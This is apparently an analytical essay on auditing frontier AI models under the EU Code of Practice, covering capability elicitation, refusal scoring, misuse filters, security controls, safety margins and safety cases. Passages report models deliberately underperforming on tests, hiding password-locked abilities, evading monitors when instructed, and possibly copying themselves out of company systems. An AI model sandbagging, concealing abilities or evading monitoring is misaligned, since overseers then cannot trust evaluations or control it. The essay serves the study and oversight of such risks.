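| Requirement | What an auditor can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Sample sizes, repeat runs, steps to keep test questions out of the training data | Whether a remaining flaw could have changed the result |
| External validity | Whether the provider documented how the test differs from real conditions | Whether the differences matter |
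| Reproducibility | Whether a second run with the same code gives a similar score | How similar it has to be |
| State-of-the-art elicitation | Which techniques the provider used, and when | Whether a better one was available |
| Matching misuse actors | Whether the test used the tools and budget in the risk scenario | Whether the scenario is realistic |
| Matching expected use | Whether the test used the same tools as planned products | Which other uses the provider can rule out |
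| Qualified team | A relevant PhD, publications or three years' work | Whether the team has the right mix of expertise |
| Adequate time | Number of business days | Whether that was enough for this test |
| Adequate computation | Token limits, number of parallel runs and repeats | Whether more would have changed the result |

The duty to match misuse actors gives the auditor an outside standard for judging the test, but the provider also writes the risk scenario. If the scenario involves a lone student with a chatbot subscription, a modest test will do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends basing the effort on what relevant adversaries could realistically achieve with their resources. One possible figure is the budget of up to €1 million in the Code's definition of non-state attackers, though the Code uses that definition for threats to the provider's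 own security. That budget would pay for 20,000 attempts at €50 each. Sixty failures in a test would be weak evidence that such a group would fail, since even a success rate of one in 1,000 would give it about 20 successes.

The Code suggests a minimum of 20 business days for most tests, including the time to design or adapt them, debug them, run them and analyse the results. An auditor can easily count the days, but the figure is only an example, so 15 days might comply for one test and 30 might be too few for another. Rerunning an old benchmark might take a week, while a new laboratory trial with human participants could take months.

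The Model Report has to describe how the provider elicited the model and scored each test, and how the scores compare across model versions and test settings. This should reveal a result like the 26% if the provider obtained one. The report's five random samples are less helpful for finding technical faults. If a bug spoiled 10% of the attempts, there would be a 59% chance (0.9^5) that none of the five samples included a spoiled attempt. With 30 samples, the chance would be about 4%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it first has to suspect that something is wrong.

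### How much elicitation has changed scores

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study for the AI Security Institute, measured how computing time and repeated attempts affect evaluation results. The researchers tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. The models could use far more tokens than usual and keep submitting new answers until they ran out of tokens or began to repeat themselves. Each model did each task ten times, and in half of the runs it received the score for each answer.

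| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Gain from the higher limit, in points | Gain from repeated submissions, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
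| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains are averages across models, and the last two columns overlap, so adding them would count some gains twice. More tokens helped a lot on two benchmarks and hardly at all on the others. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks in this study, so its 11.7 points amount to between one and two tasks.

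Some of these gains would be hard to achieve in real life. The study generally counts a task as solved if any submission was right, whereas a person using the model would have to recognise the right one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether its answers were correct and 9.3 when it did not. People sitting an exam don't get that feedback, but a hacker usually finds out quite quickly whether an exploit works.

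McFadyen and colleagues also analysed earlier results from 71 hacking challenges. All ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so even this test did not measure their maximum performance. Newer models tended to reach higher scores with large token budgets, so a test with a token limit that was adequate for last year's models may underestimate what this year's can do.

The scaffold can matter even more than the token limit. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models, each with three scaffolds, on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 6 for GPT-5.5. Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that the scaffold would matter less for more capable models, but the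 results did not support this.

The 28 points exclude attempts affected by a software fault. Counting those attempts as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points, so how technical errors are counted made as much difference as many scaffolds did. The simplest scaffold also had slightly different tools, which may explain part of the gap.

More recently, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize reported that Astra scored 63% on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, and 99% with a new adapter connecting the model to the test. Starace cites a similar gap from a 2025 study, in which an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 33% on a software benchmark with little elicitation and 62.2% with more.

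### When the model refuses or holds back

A model that refuses to answer a question about viruses may well know the answer. When OpenAI tests biological knowledge, it therefore also reports a score that counts refusals as correct answers, which it describes as a conservative upper bound. It ran four tests for its High threshold, which concerns meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats:

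| Test | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Only the test of tacit knowledge, meaning practical know-how that people rarely write down, gives a result that can fall on either side of the cut-off, depending on the scoring rule. It has 60 multiple-choice questions, so the scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers. If the 16 count as wrong, Astra scores 63%. Replacing them with random guesses among the four options would add about four correct answers and give 70%. Leaving them out, as the non-profit SecureBio does in its own tests of Astra, gives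 38 out of 44, or 86%. Counting them as correct gives 90%. All four rules are defensible, but with a cut-off of 80%, the first two put Astra below it and the last two put it above.

As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High after finding it above the cut-off on three of the four tests. If refusals counted as wrong answers, the model would have been above the cut-off on only two, and an auditor would need to know whether two were enough for a High rating.

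Martino Lena describes the refusal rule as a choice between two errors, overestimating the model's ability or missing it, and objects that the system card presents it as an ordinary technical choice. The description is fair, but a value judgement can still produce a definite criterion if the provider makes it beforehand, and OpenAI says it followed the same rule in earlier system cards.

Under this rule, a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some of Astra's reported scores mostly to safety training that made it refuse more often. The adjusted score is therefore a poor way to compare successive models. Testing a version of the model that does not refuse is more direct, and OpenAI did this for its Critical biology tests.

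A model may also recognise that it is being tested and do worse than it could, without refusing anything. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect such underperformance if the model tried to conceal it. An auditor therefore cannot rule out underperformance in Astra's real capability tests by checking that OpenAI looked for it, though this experiment is not evidence that any occurred.

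Fine-tuning may help reveal an ability that a model is hiding. *The Elicitation Game* describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Fine-tuning worked best, and showing the model a few worked examples worked reasonably well. A low score is therefore more convincing if it stays low after the provider fine-tunes the model on similar tasks. However, a model that learned to hide an ability by some other means might respond differently.

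### Whether elicitation can be standardised

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, notes that AI testing has no generally established protocol beyond the leading developers' own practices. It proposes one based partly on medicine, where most jurisdictions require researchers to register a clinical trial's methods and analysis plan in advance. An AI provider would record its goals, tests and planned analysis before testing, and later explain any changes. An auditor would then notice if the provider had planned to use four scaffolds but reported only the one with the lowest score.

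Teams at the AI Security Institute already share a checklist for elicitation experiments. It covers choosing a baseline, running a pilot study, fixing obvious failures and trying different prompts. Researchers there also report techniques that did not work, so others can avoid repeating them.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate language models, found that only 18.4% of the papers available in full text stated when the evaluation took place. Without the date, a reader cannot tell which elicitation techniques were available.

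Reporting the effort behind a score would help an auditor judge whether testing stopped too early. McFadyen and colleagues recommend showing how a model's score changes with computation instead of giving one number. They describe the remaining growth as weak if, over the last doubling of tokens, the score rose at a rate of less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase. Suppose a model scores 18% with 5 million tokens and 19% with 10 million. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is about 0.301 of a tenfold increase, so the score is rising by 1 / 0.301, or about 3.3 points, per tenfold increase. If that continued, the model would score about 22% with 100 million tokens and pass a 20% threshold. A flat curve would be more reassuring, although a time limit or poor handling of long tasks can also flatten it.

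Outsiders who rerun the provider's code will probably get 12% again, which confirms the score but not the quality of the elicitation. If they instead choose their own methods and still get less than 20%, the low score becomes much more credible.

A provider could put these ideas into one rule in its Framework: "A model is below the tier only if it scores under 20% in every set-up on our current list, including one with fine-tuning and one chosen by an outside team, and its score has stopped rising by the highest token limit." The list would specify the tools, number of attempts, token limits, how to treat refusals, and what counts as having stopped rising. Two auditors with the same records would usually agree on whether the model had met the rule.

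The main objection to standardising elicitation is that the best methods keep changing. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outsiders often improve their techniques rapidly after a model's release, so a model that fails a test with today's tools may pass it with later ones. The Forum suggests allowing for such improvements or treating results as valid for a limited time. There is also no single best set-up. In Starace's study, the best scaffold depended on the model and the difficulty of the questions.

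The Code's glossary adds to the difficulty by defining "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". A provider could follow every item on a published checklist and still fall short, since checklists generally record best practice. If the AI Office published a dated protocol and accepted it as sufficient for, say, six months, an auditor would only have to check that the provider used the right version. But for up to six months, the provider could ignore a better technique that attackers were already using. That seems acceptable for risks that develop slowly, but less so for hacking, where attackers can adopt a new scaffold within days.

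### How much testing is proportionate

A provider could always test more, but EU law limits what a regulator can demand, because the regulator's measures must be proportionate. Mougan and colleagues apply this principle to tests of AI models in an article in *Science*. Nine of them work at the AI Office, but according to the European Commission's announcement of the article (Knowledge4Policy, *New paper in Science*, 2026), they wrote in a personal capacity.

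Under the principle, a test must be suitable, necessary and balanced. It is suitable if it gives enough information about the risk, which depends on how realistic, sensitive, specific and rigorous the test is. It is necessary if no less burdensome test would be at least as effective. It is balanced if the burden does not clearly outweigh the value of the information, given the size of the provider and how dangerous the model seems. The burden includes money, staff time and intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of the model.

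The article compares three ways of testing whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, which points out the vulnerable code, is cheap. BountyBench is closer to security experts' working conditions but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers more flaws and gives statistically stronger results, but appears to cost the most. A regulator could ask for HonestCyberEval first and require the others only if there were signs of higher risk. An auditor could check whether a provider had followed this order.

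Deciding what counts as a sign of higher risk, and when to stop testing, is harder. Mougan and colleagues conclude that the choice of test requires "a scientifically grounded normative judgment". They also give considerable weight to the precautionary principle, under which testing should continue until evaluators are confident enough in their risk estimate. Their article does not specify how much confidence is enough, so a provider can argue that another month of testing would be disproportionate while the AI Office argues that the remaining uncertainty justifies it.

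Measuring the effect of extra elicitation can narrow this dispute. On SWE-Bench Pro, 14 million extra tokens per attempt raised the score by only 0.3 points, so a provider would have a good case for refusing to use more. On FrontierMath, 9 million extra tokens added nearly 12 points, and a provider that stopped at the usual limit would struggle to defend that choice. But someone has to pay for the larger test at least once to find out whether it was worth running.

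Premise 3 is fairly safe for a model that fails easy tests despite fine-tuning and ample computing time, or that scores so far below the threshold that no known elicitation effect would close the gap. The hacking model meets neither condition. It is 8 points short of its threshold, and using a different scaffold or allowing more attempts has shifted other models' scores by more than that. Its auditor can establish what the provider tried and for how long. But unless the set-up and stopping rule were fixed in advance, another competent auditor could look at the same records and decide that the provider should have tried harder.

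## Mitigation adequacy: what must follow when a threshold is crossed

How hard the testers tried matters much less when a model is far above the threshold. If the hacking model had completed 60% of its tasks and the threshold were 20%, nobody would need to argue about scaffolds. Its provider would have to add safeguards, and an auditor would have to judge whether they were good enough. The fourth premise of the argument for definite criteria is that the rules determine what the provider has to do once a model crosses a threshold.

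### Thresholds that models have already crossed

Developers report that their leading models have passed several thresholds. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, as the company's first model at the Critical level for cyber capability. OpenAI also treats it as High in biology. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that neither model had reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, and that Opus 5 had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

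METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July and draws on a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's earlier external testing had been consistent with Anthropic's view that Mythos 5 was well below the company's human engineers. The two findings may not conflict, since the July models included one that Anthropic has not released.

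What a company must do after a crossing depends first on its own policy. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A Critical model must also have safeguards that do this during development. An auditor can check whether OpenAI had safeguards in place when the policy required them. OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical and released the model two days later. The company's records should show which safeguards were running on each date, but they can't establish whether OpenAI was right to conclude that those safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

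Anthropic's voluntary policy used to require a firmer response when evidence of safety was weak. Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies' conduct on safety, criticises the third version for abandoning a unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if Anthropic could not provide enough assurance about risk (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

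The Code contains such a commitment for its signatories, since they may proceed only once they have judged the risks acceptable by their own criteria. Under Measure 4.2, they must also act if they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, and they may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But the Framework needs only a "high-level description" of the safeguards for each tier, so a provider could write "enhanced monitoring" without specifying what it must detect.

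### Security: a named attacker and a list of controls

The Code is much more concrete about protecting a model from theft than about preventing its misuse. Measure 6.1 requires the provider to set a Security Goal, which names the attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover at least insiders and a non-state team, which the Code defines as about ten professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. Samwald and colleagues add that the team already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target. Insiders include disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems.

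Appendix 4 then lists 25 security objectives and attaches specific controls to each. A provider must, for instance:

- keep a register of every device and location that holds the model's weights;
- encrypt the weights in storage and transit with at least 256-bit security, and keep the keys on a dedicated security chip;
- require multi-factor authentication for access to unreleased weights, and check who has access at least every six months;
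- carry out background checks on staff who could reach those weights;
- run models inside sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, to reduce the risk that they copy themselves elsewhere.

Two auditors who inspect the same register and encryption settings should agree on what they find. The provider may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the replacement in its Model Report. Five of the 25 controls, including encryption and outside security reviews, apply partly or wholly "as appropriate", which leaves some room for disagreement.

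The provider must have the controls in place, and they must also meet the Security Goal. It could test this by hiring a team like the one in the definition. For ten people working for four months, a budget of €1 million would allow €25,000 per person-month. If the team failed to steal the weights, that would be encouraging but not conclusive. If one such team in five would succeed, a single test would miss the weakness 80% of the time.

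The definition of the attacker may also become outdated, because it specifies the number of people and their budget but not their tools. Ten professionals with a model like Astra, which found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system, can do more in four months than the same ten could when the Code appeared in July 2025. An auditor would have to decide whether the Security Goal refers to the attackers of 2025 or those of today. The second reading fits the Code better, because the provider must set the goal in light of its models' current and expected capabilities and include any other attackers it expects. A provider that expects attacks by a foreign intelligence service therefore has to plan for them, even though the Code does not define how strong that service is.

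The Code exempts a model from all of these security duties if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible, because a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. But the Code does not specify how to compare the two. If a model were worse than the free one at mathematics but better at biology, its provider and an auditor could disagree about whether it is exempt.

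Premise 4 still holds for most of the security rules. An auditor can report that a named control is missing without deciding how much risk society should accept.

### Safety: "appropriate" and "sufficiently robust"

Measure 5.1 covers safeguards against people misusing a model and against the model causing harm by itself. These safeguards must be "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how the provider releases the model.

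| | Security rules | Safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the measures must withstand | At least insiders and a non-state team of defined size and budget | "Adversarial pressure" of no stated strength |
| Which measures | 25 objectives with listed controls, or equivalents | Eight examples, none of them compulsory |
| Figures | 256-bit encryption, access checks at least every six months | None |
| Standard to reach | The provider's Security Goal | "Appropriate" and "sufficiently robust" |

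The safety column looks much like the DSA's requirement for "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigation. The columns differ for a practical reason, which is that a company can keep almost everyone away from a model's weights but has to let millions of customers use the model. The same question about a virus might come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack, and encryption standards don't help the company tell them apart.

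The Code gives an auditor of AI safeguards something to examine. Appendix 3.3 requires providers to test whether their safeguards work, including against people trying to defeat them. The more the decision to accept a risk depends on a safeguard, the broader and deeper the tests must be. For example, a filter for biological risks needs only light testing if the model knows almost no biology, but very thorough testing if the model could coach a beginner through making a weapon and only the filter prevents it.

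An auditor can use the Model Report to tell which case applies, because the report must compare the risk from the fully elicited model to the risk with safeguards in place. If the provider rates the risk "critical" without safeguards and "low" with them, the safeguards account for the whole difference.

Appendix 3.3 lists three things that providers must consider, and OpenAI has published evidence on each for Astra. The first is how far the safeguards work as planned. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The second is whether people have already got past the safeguards. OpenAI reruns the jailbreaks it found in earlier testing to make sure that Astra resists them. The third is how likely the safeguards are to become more or less effective.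 OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade monitors when researchers instructed it to, but that it was also less likely to break safety restrictions in the first place.

An auditor could confirm the 91.5% refusal rate and still not know whether it is enough, because OpenAI's announcement gives no pass mark. The rate also covers only one layer of protection, Astra's own refusals. Separate classifiers, which are programs that look for signs of misuse, form another. Out of 1,000 such requests, 85 would get past the refusals. If the classifiers stopped nine in ten of those, about 8 or 9 would remain. But if the classifiers tended to miss the same requests as the model and stopped only half, about 42 would remain. The auditor therefore needs tests of all the layers together, as well as a score for each.

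### A filter that stops 99.5% of harmful requests

Suppose a provider's filter stops 99.5% of harmful requests in a thorough test of the whole system, so about 5 in 1,000 get through. Whether this is adequate depends on what people are trying to do, as these invented figures show:

| Misuse | Attempts a year | Get past the filter | Share that then cause harm | Harm each time | Expected harm a year |
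|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake product reviews | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | All | €20 | €100,000 |
| Attacks on hospital computers | 2,000 | 10 | 1 in 10 | €5 million | €5 million |
| Biological attacks | 200 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 deaths | 100 deaths |

The filter is equally good in every row. Most people would accept the result for fake reviews, but few would for biological attacks. If 2,000 people a year attempted a biological attack instead of 200, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths, even with the same model and filter.

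A capability threshold describes what a model can do, not how many people will try to misuse it or how many of them have the money and skill to succeed. Amodei has written that Anthropic saw and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons, so the number of attempts is probably not zero. Beyond that, any provider has to guess these numbers, and an auditor could reasonably guess differently.

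#### Requests, attackers and gaps in coverage

Most attackers will not give up after one refusal. If every request had an independent 0.5% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 requests would have a 39% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^100). If the provider cut them off after three requests, the chance would be 1.5%. The filter's score is the same in both cases, so an auditor also needs to know how quickly the provider suspends suspicious users. Assuming independence is pessimistic, because a filter that reliably recognises a topic will block the hundredth request as easily as the first.

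A filter also does nothing where it isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one case that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. Anthropic first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but the filters did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. Contractors are not attackers, and the number of chats is not evidence of misuse, but the gap lasted eleven months. An auditor with a list of the places where people could use the model could have found it by checking each one.

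Small gaps can matter more than the quality of the filter. If a filter that stops 99.5% of harmful requests covers only 98% of them, the share that gets through is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.005 ≈ 0.025

or about 25 in 1,000 instead of 5. Closing the gap would do far more good than raising the filter's score to 99.9%. It is also easier to audit, because "the filter runs on all traffic" is a claim that logs can prove false.

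#### The cost of a stricter filter

A stricter filter stops more harmful requests but also blocks more legitimate work. Suppose customers send 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the filter stops 99 or 100 of those but wrongly blocks one legitimate request in 1,000. It then blocks about 10,000 legitimate requests. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, including for people who defend computer systems. A pass mark based only on stopping harmful requests would push providers towards refusing legitimate ones too, such as those that merely mention a virus.

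The AI Office could set separate limits for harmful requests that a filter lets through and legitimate requests that it blocks, with stricter limits for deadlier risks. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which could help auditors compare how serious failures are across providers. Someone would still have to choose the rating at which a provider must delay a release.

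### A safety margin of no stated size

The Code requires providers to add a safety margin when they apply their acceptance criteria. The margin must be "appropriate" for the risk and take account of three kinds of uncertainty. The model may become more capable after the assessment. The assessment may be mistaken, for instance because testers under-elicited the model or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past. The safeguards may also fail because people find ways to circumvent or disable them.

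The Code does not specify the margin's size or unit. Suppose the filter's provider will accept at most 1% of harmful requests getting through. In a test with 1,000 harmful requests, 5 get through, or 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 1.2%. As in the laboratory trial, the result depends on the auditor's choice of comparison: the filter passes if the auditor compares the limit with the measured rate, but fails if the auditor compares it with the upper end of the interval.

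The interval accounts only for chance. A provider that doubled its estimate for each of the three uncertainties would raise it from 0.5% to 4%. A provider that instead added 50% to cover all three together would get 0.75%. Both could say they had taken every item on the Code's list into account, but only the second could release the model.

The reference to past accuracy suggests a less arbitrary way to set the margin. If actual failure rates have averaged three times a provider's estimates, an auditor could expect the provider to multiply its next estimate by at least three. The filter's estimated failure rate of 0.5% would then become 1.5%, which is above the limit. This works only for providers with a record of comparing their estimates with later results. The six-monthly updates to the Model Report should gradually supply that record.

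The provider states the margin in its Model Report, which it writes after seeing the test results. The Code does not expressly require the provider to fix the size of the margin in its Framework beforehand, so a provider with a disappointing result could choose a small margin and describe it in full. Fixing the margin in advance would prevent this and add very little work for the provider.

Safety margins are hardest to check when risk is estimated in words rather than numbers. In its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as "low rather than very low". It attributed the higher rating to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Raising a rating to account for uncertainty is a reasonable kind of safety margin.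 But the Code allows such verbal ratings without specifying whether "low" is acceptable or how far it is from "very low".

### When the verdict is right and the argument is weak

METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment rating is an example of an outside party checking a provider's reasoning. The task was close to what an auditor of a Model Report would face, although METR was not judging compliance with the Code, because Anthropic writes its risk reports under its voluntary policy.

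Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks the argument into eight numbered claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use to do harm unnoticed, and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It considers undetected severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally "very unlikely", and thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. Other claims cover misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, deliberately engineered misalignment, and whether Anthropic has considered the right threats.

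Laying out the argument like this helps a reviewer see how much the conclusion depends on each claim, and a reviewer who disagrees with the conclusion can at least identify the claim responsible. Suppose "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%. The chance that a model has this hidden misalignment and that the safeguards would not contain it is then 2% × 40%, or 0.8%. If the words mean 0.5% and 75%, the chance is about 0.13%, roughly a sixth as high. Limits on what the model can do would reduce either figure further.

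Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

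The point about detecting a higher risk is the most damaging. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is higher than "low", and Anthropic's methods would give the answer "low" 90% of the time if the risk was low and 60% of the time if it was higher. Learning that the answer was "low" should then reduce the reader's 10% only to about 7%. If the methods gave the answer "low" only 10% of the time when the risk was higher, the same result would reduce it to about 1%. Anthropic's answer could be correct in both cases, but only the second set of methods would give a doubter much reason to believe it.

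The reason the risk was low also affects how long the conclusion holds. A conclusion that depends on limited capabilities may fail as soon as capabilities improve, while a working safeguard might still protect people when the next model arrives. Anthropic's next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, had stronger overall cyber capabilities than any it had released before. A provider whose case depends on what its model can't do should list a more capable model first among the conditions in its Model Report that would invalidate the case.

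METR would have given a qualified yes if asked whether the risk was low, but a no if asked whether Anthropic had shown it to be low. An audit that allowed only a pass or a fail could not report both answers. An auditor of a Model Report would have to give both, because the Code requires that the risk be acceptable (Measure 4.1) and that the report justify that conclusion (Measure 7.2).

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal version of the risk report, so they could examine Anthropic's reasoning but not independently check the evidence behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR's conclusions did not change while Anthropic reviewed the draft.

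In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) also reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Opus 4.6 and found the reasoning weak in several places. In both cases, the reviewers could identify poor arguments even though they could not name a numerical limit for the risks.

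### Safety cases as something to audit

Other industries call a document of this kind a safety case. It makes an overall claim, such as "this model is safe enough to release", divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model was misaligned. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

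The filter's provider might argue that the risk of biological misuse is acceptable because the filter sees every request, it stops at least 99% of the harmful ones, staff suspend suspicious accounts within an hour, and nobody outside the company can obtain the weights. An auditor can check the first claim against traffic logs, the second against test results, the third against timestamps and the fourth against the security controls. At Anthropic, the unfiltered contractor chats would have disproved the first claim. The auditor can also look for missing claims. For example, if a business customer can build a product with the filter switched off, the risk could be unacceptable even if all four claims are true.

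Competent auditors will often agree that a claim has no evidence behind it, even if they would disagree about how much risk is acceptable. This is the best reply to the complaint that the safety rules have no pass mark. FTI similarly found that X had halved a risk rating without explaining why. A safety case makes such gaps easier to find because the company has to write down each step of its argument. It can also contain exact commitments. For example, OpenAI has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and an auditor could verify that by timing it. Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on how much harm the model could do in that time.

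Ajeya Cotra, who writes about risks from advanced AI, thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on those tests. OpenAI concedes part of this, calling safety cases an aspiration and acknowledging that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

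Cotra's objection is stronger for loss of control than for misuse. To test a misuse filter, a provider can send it thousands of harmful requests and count the failures, and an outside team can repeat the test. No comparable test can measure how often a model would resist human control in a situation that has never occurred. For that risk, an auditor may find a well-organized argument with weak evidence for every claim, which is roughly what METR found.

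Even when a safety case has no gaps, the company still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a group of the company's own leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Suppose two providers submit equally careful safety cases for equally capable models. One shows that its safeguards would allow about one biological attack every 500 years, the other shows that its safeguards would allow one every 25 years, and both call their risk acceptable. An auditor who checks only for missing evidence and faulty reasoning would have to pass both cases.

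## Who settles disputes over "appropriate" and "state of the art"

An auditor can say in a report that one biological attack every 25 years is too many, but the provider is free to disagree. The fifth premise of the argument for definite criteria is that someone other than the provider can settle such disputes. Under the AI Act, the European Commission does this through the AI Office, and the Court of Justice has the final say. Neither the Commission nor the Court had published a ruling on the Code by early December 2026, so providers and auditors still have to work out for themselves what its vaguest words require.

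### What the Code's open words mean

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A provider may achieve that purpose through best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative than either. Samwald and colleagues define best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept at a given time as best for assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice.

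Two auditors could read "necessary" in opposite ways. Suppose a provider retrains its misuse filter every three months. Monthly retraining would cost another €2 million a year and stop a few more harmful requests. One auditor might treat "necessary" as a minimum and ask for monthly retraining because it lowers the risk further. Another might treat it as a limit and accept the current schedule because the risk already meets the provider's acceptance criteria. The Code's recitals, which introduce its aims, support both readings. One says measures should be proportionate to the risk, and another says appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

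The definition of best practice depends on what providers accept. Suppose ten of twelve developers test hacking ability with one scaffold and no fine-tuning, and regard this as the best method. It would arguably be best practice even if academic researchers had shown that fine-tuning reveals more. If all twelve later cut back their testing to save money and persuaded themselves that the cheaper test was just as good, the cheaper test would become best practice. The Code does not specify how many providers have to accept a method. An auditor would also struggle to count how many do, because most of the evidence is in Frameworks and Model Reports that the public sees only in summary, if at all.

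The state of the art is a better safeguard against this, since it includes research as well as companies' habits. The Code requires at least state-of-the-art techniques both for elicitation and for testing safeguards. But if the definition is read literally, a provider could use the best technique anyone knows and still fall short. If one developer invents a better scaffold, it is the state of the art. Once all twelve use it and regard it as the best method, it becomes best practice, and the state of the art must then be something beyond it.

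The Code's rule of interpretation should prevent this. Signatories agree to interpret every commitment in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The Code calls this "purposive interpretation" and describes it as particularly important because AI develops so quickly. Demanding a technique that does not exist would not serve that objective. The rule also counts against providers that follow only the letter of the Code. If an outside team gets a model for the suggested 20 business days but the server is down for eight of them, the team has had 12 days of access under a purposive reading.

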